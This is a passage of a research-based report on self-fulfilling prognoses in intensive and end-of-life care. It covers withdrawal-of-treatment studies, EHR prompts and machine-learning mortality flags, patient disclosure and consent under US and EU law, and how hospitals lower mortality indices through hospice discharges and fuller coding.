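The two-test rule has done well where doctors could check it. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest. It matched them with patients from South Korean and Italian studies in which doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities six months later.

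None of the 202 matched Korean and Italian patients with two or more unfavourable results had a good outcome. Allowing for chance, the true share with a good outcome could be up to about 2%. Withdrawing life support from patients with such results seems to have prevented almost no good recoveries.

The results were much worse when the researchers matched patients regardless of their test results. Of the matched patients, 18% in Korea and 26% in Italy had a good outcome, compared with one of the 298 trial patients matched to the Koreans. Everyone who recovered well had at most one unfavourable test result. Doctors in the trials had withdrawn treatment from many such patients, although their prognosis was uncertain under the 2021 guidelines. Both trials enrolled patients before those guidelines came out and had their own criteria for withdrawal.

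The same study gives reason for caution about the size of the loss. Among all eligible patients in the four studies, including those who had woken early, 31% to 32% had a good outcome whether or not doctors withdrew life support. The main difference was that 4% survived with severe disability where doctors withdrew it, compared with 10% to 12% where they did not. The studies also differed in other ways that could hide a modest loss, such as the causes of the cardiac arrests.

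Goetze and colleagues followed 101 German patients who were still in a coma after 72 hours and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later, but none of the 16 patients with two or more unfavourable results in the second week did.

Testing in the first week was less reliable. One of 15 patients with two unfavourable results recovered well, and neither of that patient's results was still unfavourable by the second week. Doctors relying on the first reflex test would have wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 18% of the patients who recovered, compared with 3% if they used the latest test. Waiting 72 hours therefore reduces mistakes but does not remove them, and repeating the tests reduces them further.

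The German study also left out 39 patients whose treatment had stopped in the first four weeks. Their test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly with continued care. That suggests doctors in these hospitals mostly withdrew treatment from people who would not have recovered well.

### Prompting doctors to offer comfort care

In the studies so far, doctors decided for themselves when to raise withdrawal. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompts in the electronic record would change what intensive care clinicians did. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran the trial with Atrium Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, between 2018 and 2020. It covered 3,500 hospital stays in 17 intensive care units, all by patients who had a serious chronic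 illness and had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours.

The trial compared usual care with two prompts, used separately and together. One asked clinicians to predict whether the patient would be alive in six months and, if so, how well the patient would function. The other asked whether they had offered comfort-focused care and, if not, why.

Clinicians made these forecasts themselves, without a machine learning model. The software selected patients by diagnosis and time on a ventilator. PulmCCM's *Atrium Health and UPenn test pressuring doctors to offer more comfort care*, a critical commentary, describes an algorithm that predicted which patients had a short life expectancy, but it also lists the diagnoses and the 48-hour rule that the software used.

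Neither prompt shortened hospital stays, which was the trial's main aim. The prompt for a prognosis changed nothing that the researchers measured. With the comfort-care prompt, clinicians ordered comfort care after 3.6 days instead of 4.5, and 10.9% of patients left hospital for hospice, compared with 7.3% under usual care. After adjustment, the difference in hospice discharges was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 10. Patients whose clinicians received both prompts also went to hospice more often, though that result was borderline.

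Chance could explain some of this, since the researchers looked at 22 secondary outcomes and about one in 20 would be expected to differ by chance alone. In Alex Smith's podcast discussion *Nudges for prognosis and comfort care in the ICU*, Courtright accepted this criticism as fair but pointed out that a prompt about comfort care would be expected to cause these changes.

PulmCCM's main objection is that hospitals used the record system to harass doctors into raising withdrawal with patients who might recover, some of them middle-aged. It argues that the hospitals crudely assumed anyone with heart failure or lung disease who spends two days on a ventilator is a candidate for withdrawal. Doctors who had not offered comfort care had to give their reasons where colleagues could read them. The article also questions the hospital group's financial motives.

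The two sides disagree about how often the prompts appeared and whether clinicians had to respond. PulmCCM describes a message that reappeared with every order a doctor placed. Jaspal Singh, who led the work at Atrium, says it appeared about once a day. The trial's registration, as reproduced on trials.co, describes "requiring" clinicians to record a prognosis and justify not offering comfort care, but Courtright says they did not have to respond. Clinicians completed the forms for 75% of patients.

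The researchers reply that professional societies already recommend offering comfort-focused care to such patients, and that doctors tend to mention it only when they have nothing else to try. Singh found that many clinicians in smaller hospitals wanted to have these conversations but felt they lacked permission, time or skill. Scott Halpern, another of the researchers, argues that intensive care already steers people towards aggressive treatment by default, so a prompt in the other direction adds balance. He also thinks hospitals could reasonably adopt the prompts on modest evidence, because they are cheap and very unlikely to harm anyone.

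The cardiac arrest studies suggest how such a prompt could do harm. If it led a doctor to withdraw treatment from someone who would have recovered, the death would look inevitable. The best evidence against this is that deaths did not clearly differ between the groups, in hospital or up to 180 days later. Courtright concludes that the prompts brought comfort care forward for patients who were going to die. That fits the results, but the researchers did not design the trial to detect a small rise in deaths.

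The prompt for a forecast had no effect by itself, but the request to offer an alternative apparently had one. A forecast may therefore matter less than the action the software attaches to it. Even a direct warning can fail to change treatment. An Australian trial, *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments*, covered 4,268 older patients who were potentially near the end of life. Intensive care admissions did not clearly fall during the phase when researchers notified hospital teams about such patients.

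### Where machine learning comes in

Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasts that doctors made from examinations, scans and laboratory tests, and the ICH Score is a simple points scale. None of the studies above describes a patient whose treatment stopped because of a machine learning model's output. *The Prognosis After Cardiac Arrest* (Zumbrunn, Blatter and colleagues, 2025) reports that risk models for early prognosis after cardiac arrest are available but not yet widely used.

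Snarskis, Keene and Hughes (2026) suggest in *Integrating rapid response systems and patient centered goals of care discussions* that predictive models could help emergency teams identify patients unlikely to survive with an acceptable quality of life, and talk with them before moving them to intensive care. They add that nobody has yet validated an automated tool for this purpose.

*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2022) raises the concern that such tools would learn from records of past withdrawals and then apply the lesson more consistently than doctors do. Hospitals now differ a good deal. In the 2016 analysis, a patient's odds of early withdrawal were typically about 60% higher at one hospital than at another, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals. This variation is unfair to patients, but it means that some people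 whom one hospital would give up on survive at another, which shows that giving up on them would have been a mistake. If every hospital followed the same pessimistic model, there would be fewer such survivors.

Other models predict how soon a patient will die after life support is withdrawn. Some patients can donate organs after their heart stops, but usually only if they die within an hour or two of withdrawal, because the organs deteriorate as the blood supply fails. Transplant teams use scores, and more recently machine learning, to estimate whether a patient will die within that time. A good estimate can spare surgeons a wasted trip and families the disappointment of a donation that cannot go ahead.

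Developers can check these predictions properly, since doctors withdrew treatment from everyone in the data and staff recorded the time of death. The predictions become risky if doctors see them before deciding whether to withdraw treatment, because a patient's value as an organ donor could then influence the decision. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* mentions documented cases of mistaken prognosis, in which doctors delayed withdrawal so that a patient could donate organs, and the patient survived and recovered well.

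### When a self-fulfilling prognosis is wrong

Dominic Wilkinson, a doctor and ethicist, argued in 2009 that self-fulfilling prophecies are unavoidable when doctors withdraw treatment without being certain of the outcome, and that they do not in themselves make the decision wrong. An argument that doctors wronged a particular patient needs several premises:

1. The forecast led to withdrawal, and the patient died because of it.
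2. With continued treatment, the patient might have survived.
3. The patient would have accepted life in the condition that was likely to follow.
4. The people deciding did not give that possibility proper weight, or did not know about it.

Hans's death meets the opening condition no matter how badly his brain was injured. But if he would have died within days anyway, stopping treatment took little from him and may have spared him discomfort. In that case, the forecast was operative but not transformative. His death still matters to later patients, because researchers will count it as evidence that the test works. Mertens and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore worry about every self-fulfilling prognosis, since they cannot tell which deaths treatment would have prevented.

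Hans might instead have survived in a condition he would have refused. In that case, withdrawing life support changed whether he lived but respected his wishes. Research on prognosis tends to obscure this possibility by counting death and severe disability together as a "poor outcome". Among Lagebrant and colleagues' matched patients with two or more unfavourable results, 15% in Korea and 25% in Italy were alive after six months, all with severe disability. A forecast of death would have been wrong for these patients, even though their outcomes counted as poor.

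Families have to judge from what the person said and valued whether they would rather die than live with such a disability, because test results cannot settle that. Some families will reasonably choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible, as Elmer and colleagues point out. But a family told there is "no chance" when the chance is 5% cannot make that judgment properly. The doctors have wronged the family and the patient even if the family would have chosen the same with the right number.

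The hardest case is a patient who dies after doctors withdraw life support, but who would have recovered and been glad to. Mertens and colleagues consider such a death tragic but not necessarily wrong, because doctors have to act on the best evidence they have. They think doctors do wrong if they don't acknowledge that their forecast, and the decision based on it, determined an outcome that was still open. They expect doctors to explain this clearly to the family.

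That standard is lenient unless "the best evidence" includes evidence that doctors could easily have obtained. A doctor who withdraws treatment after one bad test on the first day does not meet it, because two more days and a second test would have greatly reduced the chance of a mistake. But while continuing treatment for weeks or months would reveal more mistakes, it would also leave more people alive in a state some of them would have dreaded.

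For the same reason, researchers cannot continue treatment just to find out whether forecasts are right. Mertens and colleagues think the current patient's interests usually come first, so hospital records will continue to contain hidden errors. They recommend that researchers withhold new test results from the treating doctors where this is safe, and exclude patients whose care was influenced by the results. They also recommend working with countries where life support is rarely withdrawn.

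In their view, developers should ideally not train models on outcomes that current tests have influenced, and should clearly flag this if they do. King and Mertens link this to accountability, because people who make and use a forecast have no reason to correct it if they do not admit their part in the outcome, and the next model then inherits the mistake.

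## What patients are told and what they agree to

Mertens and colleagues want doctors to tell a family when a forecast helped to decide whether the patient lived. Patients whom software has flagged seldom hear that there was a forecast at all. A hospital could ask them to agree to any of four things:

- the use of their medical records to build or run the model
- the calculation of a score about them in particular
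- hearing the score, or at least hearing that it exists
- the conversation, referral or change of treatment that follows

A patient may reasonably let researchers learn from her records but not want to know what the records suggest about her. She may also welcome a talk about her wishes but dislike that software prompted it. In the American hospitals that have described their systems, staff mostly ask patients about the care, and not about research on their records, whether they want to know the prediction, or the software's role.

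### Records and scores

A US hospital does not have to ask patients before running a model on their records for their own care. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets hospitals use records without permission for treatment and for their own operations. Research normally requires consent, but an ethics board can waive it if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk and the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver. Minimal risk is roughly the risk people face in daily life or in a routine examination.

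Ethics boards waived the consent requirement for the Pennsylvania and Tennessee trials. Takvorian and colleagues give minimal risk to participants as the reason, and Parikh and colleagues add that their study evaluated a health system initiative. The Tennessee researchers did obtain consent before they phoned patients with questions about their quality of life, but nobody asked patients whether software could search their records and score their need for palliative care.

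Researchers gave clinicians more say than they gave patients. In the 2024 Pennsylvania trial, 4 of the 167 eligible clinicians chose not to take part. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues, 2024) describes a sharper contrast in an Indiana pilot, where a model estimated the risk of death within 30 days for patients transferred from other hospitals. The university's ethics board classed the pilot as quality improvement and waived patients' consent. At a session for the hospital doctors, the researchers explained how they had built the model, showed every variable in it and obtained the doctors' verbal consent.

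The researchers recorded the doctors' answers to each alert, so they may have asked the doctors partly because they were studying them too. But patients could enter the pilot only if they were able to make decisions or had a representative who could, so the researchers could have asked the patient or a representative in every case.

Still, there are sensible reasons for not asking patients. The software has to score everyone to find the few at high risk. If the Pennsylvania clinics had asked thousands of people for permission to estimate their chance of dying, the question would have frightened some who were in little danger. Others would have refused, perhaps including some who most needed a conversation. Doctors have always judged patients' prognoses without asking permission, and few people would want them to stop.

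Unlike a doctor forming a private opinion, the software scores every patient, whatever brought them in, and can show the score to many staff. For *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department*, Petersson, Vincent and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 managers, doctors and nurses in southern Sweden, where the regional authority had developed a model to predict unexpected death within 30 days of an emergency visit. The staff had not yet used it. Some doubted that it was right to screen everyone automatically, including people with minor problems.

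### What flagged patients hear

In *An experiment in end-of-life care*, Robbins (2020) investigated early mortality alerts for the health news site STAT. Her article covers Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and a group of cancer clinics near Seattle. She found that clinicians almost never told patients that AI had helped to prompt the conversation about end-of-life care, and all the project leaders she contacted discouraged clinicians from mentioning it. Low (2020) reproduces the article in full in *How AI Is Beginning To Contribute To the End of Life Conversation*.

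Samantha Wang, a doctor at Stanford, kept finding the same man on her daily list of patients at high risk of dying within a year. He was in his forties and had been in intensive care with a viral infection. Wang guessed that he had about an even chance of doing well a year later, and she would not normally have put him first for a talk about his treatment wishes. Because his name kept coming up, she asked him what he thought of his time on a ventilator and whether he would go through it again to live longer. He said he would.

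The man gave his views on future treatment, but he presumably did not know why his doctor had raised it that day. Wang told Robbins that hearing about a computer's prediction of death would be "very, very devastating" for patients. Nigam Shah, one of the leaders at Stanford, was more concerned that a clinician with 30 or 40 minutes would have to spend most of them answering questions about an algorithm.

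A second STAT article, *Patients aren't being told about the AI systems advising their care* (Robbins and Brodwin, 2020), describes an emerging consensus among doctors, hospital executives and developers that telling patients about these systems has little value and many drawbacks. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, has pointed out that hospitals assume they don't need to tell patients, and that nobody has really defended this assumption.

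Ravi Parikh said the Pennsylvania team told clinicians that a flag alone was not a good enough reason to hold a conversation, because the algorithm could be wrong. Clinicians who followed that advice could always give the patient another honest reason for the talk. But conversations with flagged patients roughly quadrupled once the messages began in the 2019 trial, so the flag must often have determined whether the talk happened that day.

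The conversation guide used at Stanford and Pennsylvania instructs clinicians to ask the patient's permission before the talk and to check how well she understands her condition. In Tennessee, patients who were offered a palliative care visit could decline it, and more than a third did, though they had no choice about being scored.

Little seems to have changed since 2020. In April 2026, when clinicians at the hospital group in Buffalo were about to get the one-year risk index, Filadora and colleagues told them in a memo not to give patients a "chance of dying" message, and to discuss palliative care options and the patient's goals instead. The memo has no advice for a clinician whose patient asks directly what the index predicts.

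A patient might also come across the prediction online. *The 21st Century Cures Act*, a paper on hospital clinicians' views of that law, explains that since April 2021 US hospitals have had to release notes, laboratory results and scan reports to patients' portals without delay. It is unclear whether hospitals must also release a score that software calculates in the background, and they may handle it differently. But if a doctor types the predicted risk into a progress note, the patient can normally read it as soon as the note is filed, perhaps at home with nobody to explain it. The Swedish emergency staff wanted to keep the score out of the record for this reason.

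### Does a flag only prompt a talk?

The consent waivers depend on the view that these systems carry minimal risk. The usual reason given is that a flag only leads to a conversation that good doctors should be having anyway. The doctor can ignore the flag, and the patient can decline the conversation. In the 2024 Pennsylvania trial, only 8 of the 2,267 patients assigned to receive a short survey before their visit reported concerns, and 56 unsubscribed. In Tennessee, deaths did not visibly rise.

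The survey figures offer little reassurance, because only 1,260 patients opened the survey and people cannot complain about a flag they don't know about. A bigger problem is that the researchers wanted the conversations to change treatment. The Pennsylvania and Tennessee teams both measured how many patients received cancer drugs in their last two weeks of life, and counted a fall as a benefit. An alert can therefore lead a patient to stop chemotherapy, as well as prompt a conversation.

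Robbins's article describes a woman with breast cancer that had spread to her liver. She was responding well to chemotherapy tablets, though she often complained that they wore her out. Software from the company Jvion listed her among the patients most likely to die within a month. Her doctor, Sibel Blau, was surprised and called her in the same day. Her tests seemed fine and she went home, where she collapsed. She had sepsis from a urinary infection, and antibiotics cured it.

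Later the software flagged her again. This time Blau sat down with her, and the woman said she was tired of the chemotherapy and just wanted to go. She stopped treatment, entered hospice care and died a few months later.

Blau was grateful for both flags. The first may have helped to save the woman's life, and the second led to a question that let her say what she wanted. She might have made the same choice without the second flag, but a risk score prompted the conversation in which she decided whether to go on living with treatment that was working.

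The trials can still be defended as minimal risk, because the message only added a reminder to ordinary care, in which oncologists also discuss prognosis and patients also stop treatment. That description would not cover a doctor who consulted the same score before deciding whether to offer a patient intensive care. In Buffalo, clinicians can consult the index on the patient's page, and Filadora and colleagues introduced it as part of a programme to shorten hospital stays and improve access to palliative care. A hospital that installs such an index for routine use, outside research, does not have to persuade an ethics board that the risk is minimal.

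### Should patients hear the score?

Most patients say they want to know what their doctors know. In the 2024 Pennsylvania survey, 88.3% of the 1,166 respondents wanted "all the details" from their care team, and 62.1% were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. Nearly half of the patients chosen for the survey did not answer, and they may include people who would rather not think about their illness. Even if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, 45% of all the patients chosen wanted all the details.

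At least 588 people, half of those who replied, must have given both answers. A doctor who expects a frank prognosis to persuade patients to accept less treatment would be wrong about many of these people.

Most of the 1,030 patients who asked for all the details had no documented serious illness conversation within six months. Across the two groups that received the survey, 294 patients had one. Even if all 294 had asked for all the details, 736 of the 1,030 (71%) would still have had no documented conversation. Some of them surely had good talks that nobody recorded on the template.

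The survey question was about information from the care team in general, though. A patient may want her oncologist to be frank but not want a percentage from a computer. For *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with glioblastoma (an aggressive brain cancer), 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons about a model that predicts survival and quality of life. The participants were few, and all the patients and caregivers were white. Their reasons are therefore more useful than the counts, which don't show how common each view is.

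#### Reasons to tell

Some of the caregivers wanted the prediction because it would have changed what they did. One caregiver's family had believed an operation would give their relative another year. The caregiver said that with better information they would not have put him through it. Others wanted to know what the coming months would be like. One patient had worried that doctors would soften the truth because she was upset, and she thought a computer would not.

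Knowing also gives people time to prepare. For *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 cancer doctors, nurses and social workers in New York about a planned model to predict death within six months. A social worker said many of her Chinese immigrant patients ask for a number because they have a funeral to arrange and relatives to speak to before they die. A nurse practitioner suggested that patients might visit somebody they had not seen for ten years.

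Trust is another reason to tell patients about a model, even those who would not want to know its prediction. A caregiver in the glioblastoma study said she would stop trusting the doctors if they used a model without telling the family and it was wrong. A hospital that says nothing risks losing that trust if patients find out, and they now have several ways to do so, including reading their own notes. A patient who knew about a flag could also point out a mistake in the record behind it, such as a diagnosis that belongs to someone else.

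#### Reasons not to tell

Clinicians most readily object that a prediction would distress the patient. One of the Swedish staff compared it to handing the patient a death sentence. An oncologist in New York said that dying patients often reach a kind of peace as they tire, and that he did not want to disturb it. In the glioblastoma interviews, 7 of the 14 caregivers and 5 of the 13 patients worried that a prediction would take away hope, but only one of the 15 surgeons did. The surgeons were mostly concerned about accuracy.

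These fears are largely untested because hardly any hospital has told patients their scores. In *Risky business*, Walsh, McKillop and colleagues (2021) looked for research on how to communicate the results of predictive models to patients and found only ten studies that qualified. The earlier trial in which trained clinicians' patients became less anxious shows that a careful conversation about prognosis need not do harm, but it did not test how people react to a computer's estimate.

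A stronger objection is that patients may mistake a prediction for a certainty. A patient with a predicted risk of one in three will probably live, and another good model might give her a different figure, but she may hear only that a computer has predicted her death. Doctors can make the same mistake. Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, asked 18 trainee family doctors in Canada about an imaginary tool that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left. One looked forward to the "certainty" of a "deadline" on which the doctor, patient and family could all agree, though no existing model offers anything close to that certainty.

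Ron Li, one of the leaders at Stanford, told Robbins that the probabilities were not accurate enough to show and that clinicians would not interpret them properly. That is a good argument against giving a patient the number, but a weak one against telling her that she was flagged. A doctor could say that the hospital uses software to find people who might benefit from a talk about their wishes, and that it picked her out. She would then know why the subject had come up, without a percentage to misread. She might well ask what the software looks for, and the doctor would need to be ready to tell her honestly that it estimates the risk of death.

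Some people do not want to know, and they have a right not to. The trainees in Canada thought the choice had to be the patient's, and several feared that a patient would spend the remaining time counting down to death. In *Perspectives of people living with Parkinson's disease on personalized prediction models*, most participants wanted a personal prediction, often to prepare themselves or their families, and some hoped to stop it from coming true. Others feared becoming depressed or feeling forced to enjoy the good time they had left. Preferences could also depend on the outcome being predicted and change over time, so it is not enough for a doctor to ask once.

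A patient's right not to know her risk of dying is hard to respect, because when a doctor asks whether she wants to hear it, she learns that there is a risk worth discussing. The conversation guide avoids part of this problem by having clinicians ask every patient how much she wants to know about what lies ahead. A patient who wants only the outline can say so before anyone mentions a prediction.

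Patients also differ in how they want to receive AI results. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, one patient wanted to see them in the portal first, because visits leave little time to think. Another wanted staff to bring people into the office, sit down with them and explain everything. For a prediction of death, telling people in person seems much safer as a default, though it takes staff time that hospitals are short of.

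According to the ethics paper *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine*, the duty to inform patients arguably grows when an algorithm accurately identifies a serious condition that doctors can prevent or treat, though poor precision complicates that duty. A mortality flag doesn't fit this standard well because it does not identify a condition. Blau learned only afterwards that the first flag had coincided with an infection she could treat.

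Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* presents a framework by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, based on how much harm a tool could do and whether patients could act on the information. A reminder to an oncologist carries little direct risk, but a patient who knew of it could ask for the conversation, postpone it, bring her daughter or query the record. By that test, hospitals can reasonably argue that such reminders don't need formal consent, but they have a weak case for not telling patients about them.

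### Consent in tiers

Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, reviewed 15 studies, including the 2019 Pennsylvania trial and the Mayo Clinic's hospital trial. They found that researchers rarely described patients' consent to AI processing of their data, and that no study involved patients as partners in the design. They call for explicit, tiered consent, plain explanations for patients and a right to choose care without AI.

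Tiered consent would let a patient agree to some uses and refuse others. Peerawong and colleagues do not set out the tiers, but natural ones would be using the patient's records, calculating the score, telling the patient the score and providing later care based on it. They also accept a valid ethics committee waiver in place of consent, a condition the Pennsylvania trial already meets. The proposal would therefore change less in research than in routine care, where hospitals need neither consent nor a waiver.

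A right to care without AI is hard to provide. The Pennsylvania software scores patients days before they arrive, so a patient could refuse only if the clinic had told her about it earlier. Refusing might also leave her worse off, because until clinicians reliably ask patients what they want without being prompted, she would probably be less likely to be asked.

Some of the Canadian trainees suggested that doctors discuss the tool with patients first and ask whether they want their information put into it. That would work well for a calculator that a doctor opens during an appointment, but much less well for background software, because nobody is talking to the patient when it runs.

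### Rights under European law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital generally does not need consent to use health data for care. But Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people what it does with their data and why, whether it collected the data from them or from somebody else. Under Article 15, people can also ask what data it holds about them and receive a copy.

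A stored risk score is information about a person, so it would normally fall under Article 15. Even if the Swedish staff kept the score out of the online record, they could still have to give it to a patient who requested her data. National law can limit access, for example to protect a patient's health.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include explicit consent and specific legal authorisation, with tighter conditions for health data. Where such a decision is allowed under a contract or by consent, the person can demand a human review, give her own view and contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle her to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision and its likely consequences.

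The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has weakened the kind of defence hospitals can make, that their software decides nothing because a doctor reads the message and chooses what to do. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that gives lenders scores of people's ability to pay. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* explains that such scoring is prohibited in principle.

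The reasoning probably would not apply to a text message that oncologists often ignore, and the talk it prompts is hardly comparable to being refused a loan. A hospital would be in a much weaker position if it refused intensive care to everyone whose predicted risk was above a cut-off and doctors signed the forms as a matter of routine. An automatic referral to palliative care falls between the two because the patient can still refuse the visit.

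In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company does not have to hand over the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It must explain the procedure and principles it applied, and if the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the dispute can go to a closed hearing.

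If a court applied the same standard to a mortality score, the hospital could not satisfy it by listing 559 inputs or by replying that the vendor keeps its formula secret. It would have to tell the patient something she could use, such as which results raised her risk and whether a different value would have taken her below the threshold. But both rulings concerned credit, and it is uncertain how judges would apply them to medicine. Patients in the United States can request their records under HIPAA, but no general federal law gives them a right to contest an automated assessment.

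#### The Danes in life2vec

The people whose records were used to build life2vec did not give individual consent either. Danish authorities collect the register data while running taxes, hospitals and benefits. The Danish Data Protection Act, which supplements the GDPR, lets researchers process even sensitive data without consent for statistics or studies of significant importance to society. It forbids anyone to use the same data later for other purposes. Researchers from approved institutions work with the records on the national statistics office's own servers, where codes replace people's identity numbers.

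The Act also removes the right of access under Article 15 when an organisation holds data purely for research or statistics. The life2vec team tested its predictions on 100,000 people without knowing who they were, and none of them could have demanded to see a score. They also had no say over the use of their records or the scoring. But the scores did not affect anyone's care, and the ban on other uses prevents the team from passing a prediction to somebody's doctor, employer or insurer. The ban covers only the research data. A hospital or insurer that built a similar model from its own records would need its own legal basis, and the ordinary rules would apply to the people it scored.

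## What hospitals and insurers gain from the prediction

Danish law keeps life2vec's scores away from insurers, but only because the scores come from research data. Hospitals and insurers that predict deaths for their own purposes usually have money or a public rating at stake. This influences which patients they look for and what they count as success, though it does not make a prediction wrong or the care that follows it bad.

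### The mortality index

American hospitals compare themselves with one another by a mortality index:

mortality index = observed deaths / expected deaths

The expected deaths come from another mortality model, which uses the diagnoses and other facts in the hospital's billing data to estimate each patient's risk of death. The hospital's expected deaths are the sum of those risks. *Update on Hospital Mortality Measures and Their Implications* (Cassel, 2020) compares two hospitals that each lost 3% of their patients. One had 3 deaths where the model expected 2, an index of 1.5. The other had sicker patients, so the model expected 8 deaths, and it had 6, an index of 0.75.

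Suppose a hospital has 20 expected deaths and 18 observed deaths, an index of 0.90. It then arranges for six of the 18 dying patients to enter hospice. If the index counts only deaths during the hospital stay, the count falls to 12 and the index to 0.60, even though none of the patients lived longer.

The patients need not even leave the building. A hospital can discharge someone on paper and readmit her to hospice care in the same bed, and she then counts as having survived her hospital stay. Whether this improves a hospital's rating depends on who does the rating. Cassel set out the main methods as they stood in February 2020:

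| Who measures | Deaths counted | A patient who enters hospice on day five and dies on day seven |
|---|---|---|
| Vizient and Premier, which compare hospitals for their members | In hospital | Counts as a survivor |
| Medicare | Anywhere, within 30 days of admission | Counts as a death |
| US News & World Report | Anywhere, within 30 days of admission | Counts as a death |
| Healthgrades | Both kinds | Left out altogether for 13 conditions |

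Moving a patient to hospice does not improve a hospital's mortality score at US News, and it rarely does so at Medicare, the US public insurance for people aged 65 and over. Medicare's score excludes patients who were in hospice during the year before admission or entered it on the first day of the stay, but a later move makes no difference. Cassel calls in-hospital mortality "more easily gamed" and 30-day mortality a better guide to the quality of care.

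Hospital managers care about both in-hospital and 30-day mortality. Medicare adjusts its payments to hospitals partly by their 30-day mortality for a few conditions. A national ranking of 100 top hospitals, described in an April 2026 Business Wire release, uses ten measures, including in-hospital mortality, 30-day mortality, length of stay, cost per discharge and profit margin. Moving patients to hospice earlier can improve several of these. Medicare also generally pays a fixed sum per admission, so the hospital keeps what it saves on a shorter stay, although since October 2018 Medicare has reduced some payments when a patient leaves for hospice unusually early.

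### BJC: from 0.92 to 0.62

BJC HealthCare, a hospital group based in St Louis, worked with researchers at Washington University to build a programme around a mortality model. *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's first four years, from December 2020 to the end of 2024, in eight of the group's ten adult hospitals. When the model flagged a patient, a staff member personally messaged the doctor. BJC also trained more than 300 clinicians and expanded its palliative care teams.

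The programme identified 13,976 patients, and doctors answered 93% of the messages. When a patient had no earlier conversation on record, 54% of the doctors who answered chose to start one and 24% asked the palliative care team to do it. Across the group, documented conversations about the goals of care rose from 1.2% of hospital stays in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024, and palliative care consultations rose from 2.2% to 3.6%. BJC's Vizient index fell from 0.92 to 0.62 over the same years.

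One explanation is that care came to match patients' wishes. People who would have died on a ward, perhaps after treatment they did not want, discussed their care in time and chose hospice. On this account, the index fell because the hospitals improved care, even if nobody lived longer.

The other explanation is that the statistic improved more than the care did, because Vizient counts anyone discharged to hospice as a survivor. Suppose 3% of BJC's 167,681 stays in 2024 had been expected to end in death, an invented but plausible rate. The fall in the index would then amount to roughly 1,500 deaths. BJC's hospitals held about 9,200 more conversations in 2024 than they would have at the 2021 rate. If one in six of those led to a hospice discharge that would not otherwise have happened, those discharges could account for the whole fall.

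Both explanations can be true of the same hospital, and even of the same patient. To distinguish between them, BJC would need to report how many patients went to hospice, how long they lived there, whether they had asked for it, and whether deaths within 30 days of admission had changed. The published summary does not include this information. It also has no comparison group, and 2021 was a pandemic year, so part of the fall might have happened without the programme.

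The evidence that the messages led to conversations is better. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* compared 168 high-risk patients at a hospital where doctors received the predictions with 168 similar patients at three hospitals where doctors did not. The odds of a documented conversation before discharge were about five times as high at the hospital with the messages.

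In the intensive care trial in North Carolina, the comfort-care prompt led to more patients going to hospice but did not clearly change how many had died by 180 days. This suggests that an index can miss whether such a prompt affects survival.

### Raising the expected deaths

A hospital can also lower its mortality index, the ratio of observed to expected deaths, by raising the expected number. Singh, Moses and Jackson (2025), in *Observed Over Expected*, describe how NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist Hospital worked on both numbers. To reduce observed deaths, it met regularly with its hospice partner, hired more palliative care staff and began hospice referrals in the emergency department. To raise expected deaths, it trained doctors to record every condition that Vizient's model uses, gave them templates for doing so and followed up with those who did not answer queries.

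In nine months of 2021 the hospital's index was above 1. In 2024 it was between 0.35 and 0.58 every month. Comparing the same season in two years shows where the change came from:

| | April to June 2022 | April to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed mortality | 2.86% | 2.20% |
| Expected mortality | 2.94% | 4.86% |
| Observed divided by expected | 0.97 | 0.45 |

If expected mortality had stayed at 2.94%, the ratio would have fallen only to 0.75, so more than half of the improvement came from the rise in expected mortality. Patients may have been sicker in 2025, and fuller records may have corrected an earlier underestimate. But a rise of two thirds in three years is large, and any part of it that came from better record-keeping did not make patients safer.

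Part of the fall in observed mortality came from patients moving to hospice, which Singh and colleagues present as both a goal of the project and better care for the dying. It may have been better care. Their flow chart shows delays with forms and notifications that probably kept some patients waiting for hospice care they had already chosen.

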